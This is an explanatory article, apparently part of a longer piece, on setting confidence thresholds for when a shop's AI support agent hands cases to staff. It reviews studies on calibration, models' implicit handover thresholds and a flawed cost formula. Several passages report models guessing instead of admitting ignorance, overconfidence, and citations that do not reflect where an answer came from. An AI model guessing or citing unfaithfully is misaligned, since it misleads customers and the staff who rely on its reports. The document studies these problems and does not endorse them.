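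A company can ask any model to state its confidence, but Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Performance Predictors* that earlier studies consistently found stated confidence to be poorly calibrated and sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

Another method is to have the model answer the same question several times. If nine of ten answers give 21 days, the confidence is 90%. Ten answers cost about ten times as much as one, and a model that has memorised the wrong limit may give it every time.

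Agreement between different models may be more informative, since they don't always make the same mistakes. Demir tested this on US court opinions in *Commit or Abstain?* (2026). A model read a passage citing an earlier case and had to pick which of five rulings the court cited it for, or answer that none was right. Gemini 3.8 Flash alone picked a wrong ruling in 18.4% of the items. When Demir accepted its answer only if a cheaper model agreed, the rate fell to 9.4%. But the share of items sent to a person even though the right ruling was listed rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

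At the shop's prices, that trade would be worthwhile, because the avoided errors would save about $3.60 per item and the extra unnecessary reviews would cost about $0.58. But the gain might be smaller for return policies, because two models could easily both default to the usual 30 days.

A company can also train a separate predictor on past answers that staff have graded. Shaikh trained one on the token probabilities of a small programming model. Its AUROC, the chance that it rated a random success above a random failure, was 0.76 once the model had finished its answer, but 0.51 near the start, hardly better than guessing. A support agent that hands over before it finishes a draft saves time, but the evidence that it needs help is much weaker at that point.

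To choose which cases to hand over, the shop needs a confidence estimate that is well calibrated and also tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Calibration alone isn't enough because, if the agent is right 85% of the time, a predictor that gives every case 85% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show which answers are more likely to be wrong.

### Choosing the threshold on graded cases

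The shop can't observe the true probability that a single answer is right, but it can have staff grade a random sample of the agent's answers, including drafts the agent would have handed over, and calculate what each threshold would have cost. The table shows an invented sample of 1,000 cases from an agent that is overconfident by about 10 points.

| Threshold | Answered | Wrong answers | Handed over | Total cost |
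|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 1,000 | 225 | 0 | $9,000 |
| 75% | 800 | 145 | 200 | $7,000 |
| 85% | 650 | 100 | 350 | $6,100 |
| 95% | 400 | 50 | 600 | $5,600 |
| Hand over everything | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | $6,000 |

The cost rule gives a threshold of 85%, but with this agent that costs more than passing every case to staff. A threshold of 95% costs the least because it corrects for the agent's overconfidence. To set it, the shop needs to know how often the answers were wrong, but not why the agent is overconfident.

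The threshold that does best on one sample does so partly by luck, so the shop should check it on other cases. Demir chose thresholds using a random 30% of the items and reported results on the other 70%.

Liu and Du set a target error rate instead of comparing costs. They chose the lowest threshold at which no more than 10% of the accepted decisions in a validation set were wrong. The threshold for decisions about whether to commit to a quote was 73.9%. On new cases, the system settled 574 decisions without a person, and 10.6% of its commitment decisions were wrong. Chance could explain the difference from the 10% target.

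An average error target can be too lenient for the least certain cases. If confidence is well calibrated, decisions with confidence just above 73.9% are wrong about 26% of the time, even though the average error rate for all accepted decisions is 10%. At the shop's prices, answering such a case would cost more than $10 on average, compared with $6 for a handover. A shop that sets only an average target may therefore answer many cases it should hand over.

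Liu and Du tested the system on 1,512 simulated decisions. Fixed pricing rules sent 42.5% to a manager, and low confidence sent 19.5% to the salesperson. The confidence estimates also helped catch risks that the rules didn't cover. In 49 cases, no rule applied but the next day's costs would push the profit margin below the company's minimum. The system sent 11 of these to the manager and 23 to the salesperson, and missed 15. The trade-off was that the manager received 90 cases that didn't need a manager's decision.

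### How many cases an error guarantee takes

A sample with no errors doesn't prove that the agent makes none. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases would be 0.99ⁿ, which is about 37% for 100 cases and just below 5% for 299. The shop therefore needs 299 error-free cases to claim, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of the agent's answers are wrong. If it finds one error, it needs 473 cases in total. It needs only 59 error-free cases to claim, with the same confidence, that the error rate is below 5%.

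Only answers above the threshold count toward the 299, so if the agent answers 40% of its cases, the shop would have to collect about 750 cases. The shop must also choose the threshold before it draws the sample. If it tries 20 thresholds on the same cases and reports the one with no errors, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

The claim is about the average answer, and it applies only to the conditions under which the shop collected the sample. An agent could be wrong in 10% of its answers about warranties and still pass if few customers ask about them. Once the shop cuts its return period from 21 days to 14, the old sample is weak evidence of whether the agent answers the headphones question correctly.

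### The thresholds that models already have

If a company tells its agent to hand over "when unsure", the model effectively sets the threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured this threshold for eight models. The main tasks were to predict whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would find a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer.

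The prompt gave the accuracy of a simple prediction rule, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan. The model made a prediction, then either acted on it or handed the case over. The researchers fitted a straight line to the handover rates to find the accuracy at which each model would hand over half the cases. The last column applies the cost rule to that accuracy.

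| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost of an error, in handovers, that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | None |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None |

A threshold over 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would hand over more than half of the cases even if its predictions were always right. Mistral Small's threshold happens to match the shop's 85%. None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the prompts didn't give the models any costs. But a company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini and kept its prompt could see far fewer handovers and many more mistakes. Neither a model's size nor its maker predicted its threshold. The study did not include today's leading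 models, so a company would have to measure its own model's threshold.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy. They removed the accuracy figure from the prompt and looked for the figure that would have produced the same handover rate. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 comparisons (66%), each covering one model and one group of similar cases. This evidence is indirect because it assumes that removing the figure changes only the model's estimate of its accuracy, not how cautious it is.

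A model's confidence can match its accuracy on average but be far off for some groups of cases. GPT-5-mini's estimated confidence averaged 80% and its accuracy was 78%, but in individual groups its confidence ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high. The shop should therefore check calibration separately for returns, refunds and warranty questions.

### Stating the costs and adding reasoning

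In a further test, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told two models that a wrong answer costs four times as much as a handover. At that ratio, the best threshold is 75%, meaning a model should hand over when its confidence is below that level. They also let the models reason for longer. The table shows the share of decisions that followed this rule.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.0% | 64.7% |
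| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The Qwen model improved clearly only with both changes, while GPT-5-mini improved with either one. The scores without stated costs are a weak baseline, since a model can't apply a cost ratio that isn't in its prompt. GPT-5-mini's error rate with both changes is more informative. It still made the wrong choice in 13% of cases, even though the prompt contained the accuracy and the cost ratio. A line of code comparing the two would have been right every time.

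The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-9B to write out the calculation. At an accuracy of 91% and a cost ratio of 4, the expected cost of acting is 0.09 × 4 = 0.36 handovers, so the model should act. The trained model made almost no mistakes, even on the film task, which was not part of its training.

But the prompt still supplied the accuracy figure. When the researchers left it out, the score fell to about 84% on the two tasks they tested. The model made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and then did the arithmetic correctly. At very high or low cost ratios, that figure often still led to the right decision, but at a ratio of 4, only 48 to 68% of decisions were right.

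The training therefore taught the model to apply the cost rule, but not to judge its own accuracy. In ordinary use, nobody gives a support agent the probability that its next answer is right. This training won't help much without a good estimate of that probability, and a company that has one can apply the rule in code.

### A trained predictor for content moderation

Bachar and colleagues tried to produce such an estimate for content moderation, where a model decides whether a text or video breaks a rule. They trained a simple linear predictor of whether the model's decision was right. It combined the probabilities of the possible labels, the model's stated confidence, and two flags for uncertain cases.

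On 1,680 texts, the predictor raised the AUROC for detecting GPT-4o-mini's mistakes from 0.84, the best result from token probabilities alone, to 0.93. On 1,500 videos, the AUROC rose from 0.84 to 0.89 for GPT-4o-mini but fell from 0.75 to 0.68 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The training sets contained about 3,500 decisions for the texts and 800 for the videos, which may partly explain the weaker results on videos. The shop could train a similar predictor on its own graded replies, but it would need a lot of them and should compare the result with a simpler measure.

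Asking these models to reason first made them more confident without improving their calibration. Reasoning did help in *Act or Escalate?*, but the models there already had an accuracy figure and only had to use it.

### Missing evidence and gaps in the policy

Bachar and colleagues let the model answer "inconclusive" and flag either that the evidence was incomplete, for example because a video had no transcript, or that the policy didn't settle the case. They propose sending cases with incomplete evidence to senior reviewers and using policy gaps to improve the guidelines.

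This distinction would suit the shop. A staff member can ask the courier for a delivery date missing from an order, but if no clause covers a parcel left with a neighbour, someone has to decide on a rule and add it to the terms.

The study offers little evidence that a model can tell the two apart. Fewer than 5% of cases had either flag, and Bachar and colleagues measured only how the cost changed when they removed both flags from the predictor, not whether the model chose the right one.

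### A formula that counts avoided errors twice

The cost results have a more serious problem. Bachar and colleagues calculate the cost of a threshold as:

Cost = error cost × missed errors + (review cost − error cost) × caught errors + review cost × unnecessary reviews

A caught error should add only the cost of the review, because the error never reaches anyone. The formula's first term already excludes caught errors, so subtracting their cost in the second term counts the benefit of catching them twice. The subtraction would be correct if the formula compared review with no review, but it would then have to leave out missed errors, which cost the same in both cases.

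Bachar and colleagues set the cost of a review at 0.64 times the cost of an error. By the cost rule, the system should accept a decision if its chance of being right, p, is above 36% (1 − 0.64). With the printed formula, the expected cost of a review, measured in errors, is 0.64 − (1 − p), and the expected cost of accepting the decision is 1 − p. Accepting has the lower expected cost only if 1 − p is below 0.32, which raises the ideal threshold to 68%. The same mistake would raise the shop's threshold from 85% to 92.5%.

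The reported savings seem to contain this mistake too. For GPT-4o-mini on the texts, the study reports a cost of $127 with no reviews and $38 with the predictor, a saving of 70%. The test set had 150 errors, so each error cost about $0.85 and each review about $0.54. The predictor sent 148 cases for review, which would cost $80. The published F1 scores imply that it also missed about 45 errors, which brings the total to about $118 and reduces the saving to 7%. For GPT-4.1-mini, the same calculation gives about $138, more than the cost of no reviews.

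The predictor still does much better than token probabilities alone, which would cost at least $207 for GPT-4o-mini. A threshold chosen with the right formula might save more. But the study doesn't show that its thresholds save much money, and a company that copied its formula would pay for too many reviews.

### How often current models guess

A handover threshold works only if the agent's confidence drops when it doesn't know the answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of factual knowledge with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in which a model can decline to answer. One of its measures is how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the right answer. Artificial Analysis, the firm that runs the test, has since removed questions that had become too easy.

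Some current models still guess more often than not. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives guessing rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol in November. Astra also gave a higher share of right answers than any other model except Claude Fable 5.2, so broad knowledge doesn't stop a model from guessing.

These rates are shares of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, not of all the answers it gives. Suppose two models each know the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions. A model that guesses on 59% of the other 400 gives 236 wrong answers, or 28% of everything it answers. A model that guesses on 10% of them gives 40, or 6%. A model could also score a perfect 0% by declining every question.

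The test provides no documents, so the rates don't predict how often a support agent will be wrong when the right article is in its input. They are more relevant when the search finds nothing useful. A model that tends to guess may then give the customary 30 days, unless its instructions or a threshold stop it.

Demir's study shows a similar tendency in citations. In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, Demir replaced the right ruling with a similar one from another case, so the right answer was "none". Six general language models still picked a ruling in 38 to 86% of these items. Four models designed to return a probability for each option did so in 30 to 61%. The most cautious of them, Jev, also answered "none" in 26% of the items where the right ruling was listed.

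A user can use the probabilities to choose between these two kinds of error by moving the threshold for "none". The shop could do the same when a customer asks to return engraved headphones and the search finds only the general clause on electronics. A suitable threshold would make the agent less likely to cite a clause that doesn't cover her case, but the agent would also hand over more cases that a clause does cover.

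### Why the threshold doesn't protect the citation

This kind of threshold can reduce wrong answers and incorrect citations, but it doesn't show whether a correct citation is faithful. The agent can be 96% confident of "21 days", and so pass the 85% threshold, whether it took the figure from the electronics article or from memory. The citation is faithful only if the figure came from the article.

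Raising the confidence threshold to 95% wouldn't separate answers based on the cited text from answers recalled from memory. It might even increase the share of answers from memory, because models tend to be confident about facts they have memorised. In a further test, Demir showed models only the citation of a legal case, without the passage that cited it. The strongest models still picked the right ruling in about three of four items. A model that remembers a case this well can be confident and right without using the text it cites.

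A measure of faithfulness couldn't replace the confidence threshold either, since an agent can cite an outdated article faithfully and be wrong.

The shop would therefore need a second estimate, of whether the article influenced the answer, and the available detectors of answers from memory are too weak to provide one. A handover would also do little good when the answer is right but the citation is unfaithful, because a staff member would give the customer the same 21 days and the same link, at a cost of $6. The shop would do better to change the 21-day limit in a sample of stored inputs and check whether the answers change to match.

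That test also shows how far the shop can trust its confidence threshold after a policy change. Suppose the shop set the threshold using cases from a year when the limit was 21 days and the agent's answers from memory were nearly always right. If the limit is then cut to 14 days, the agent may keep answering "21 days" with 96% confidence, and all of those answers will pass the threshold.
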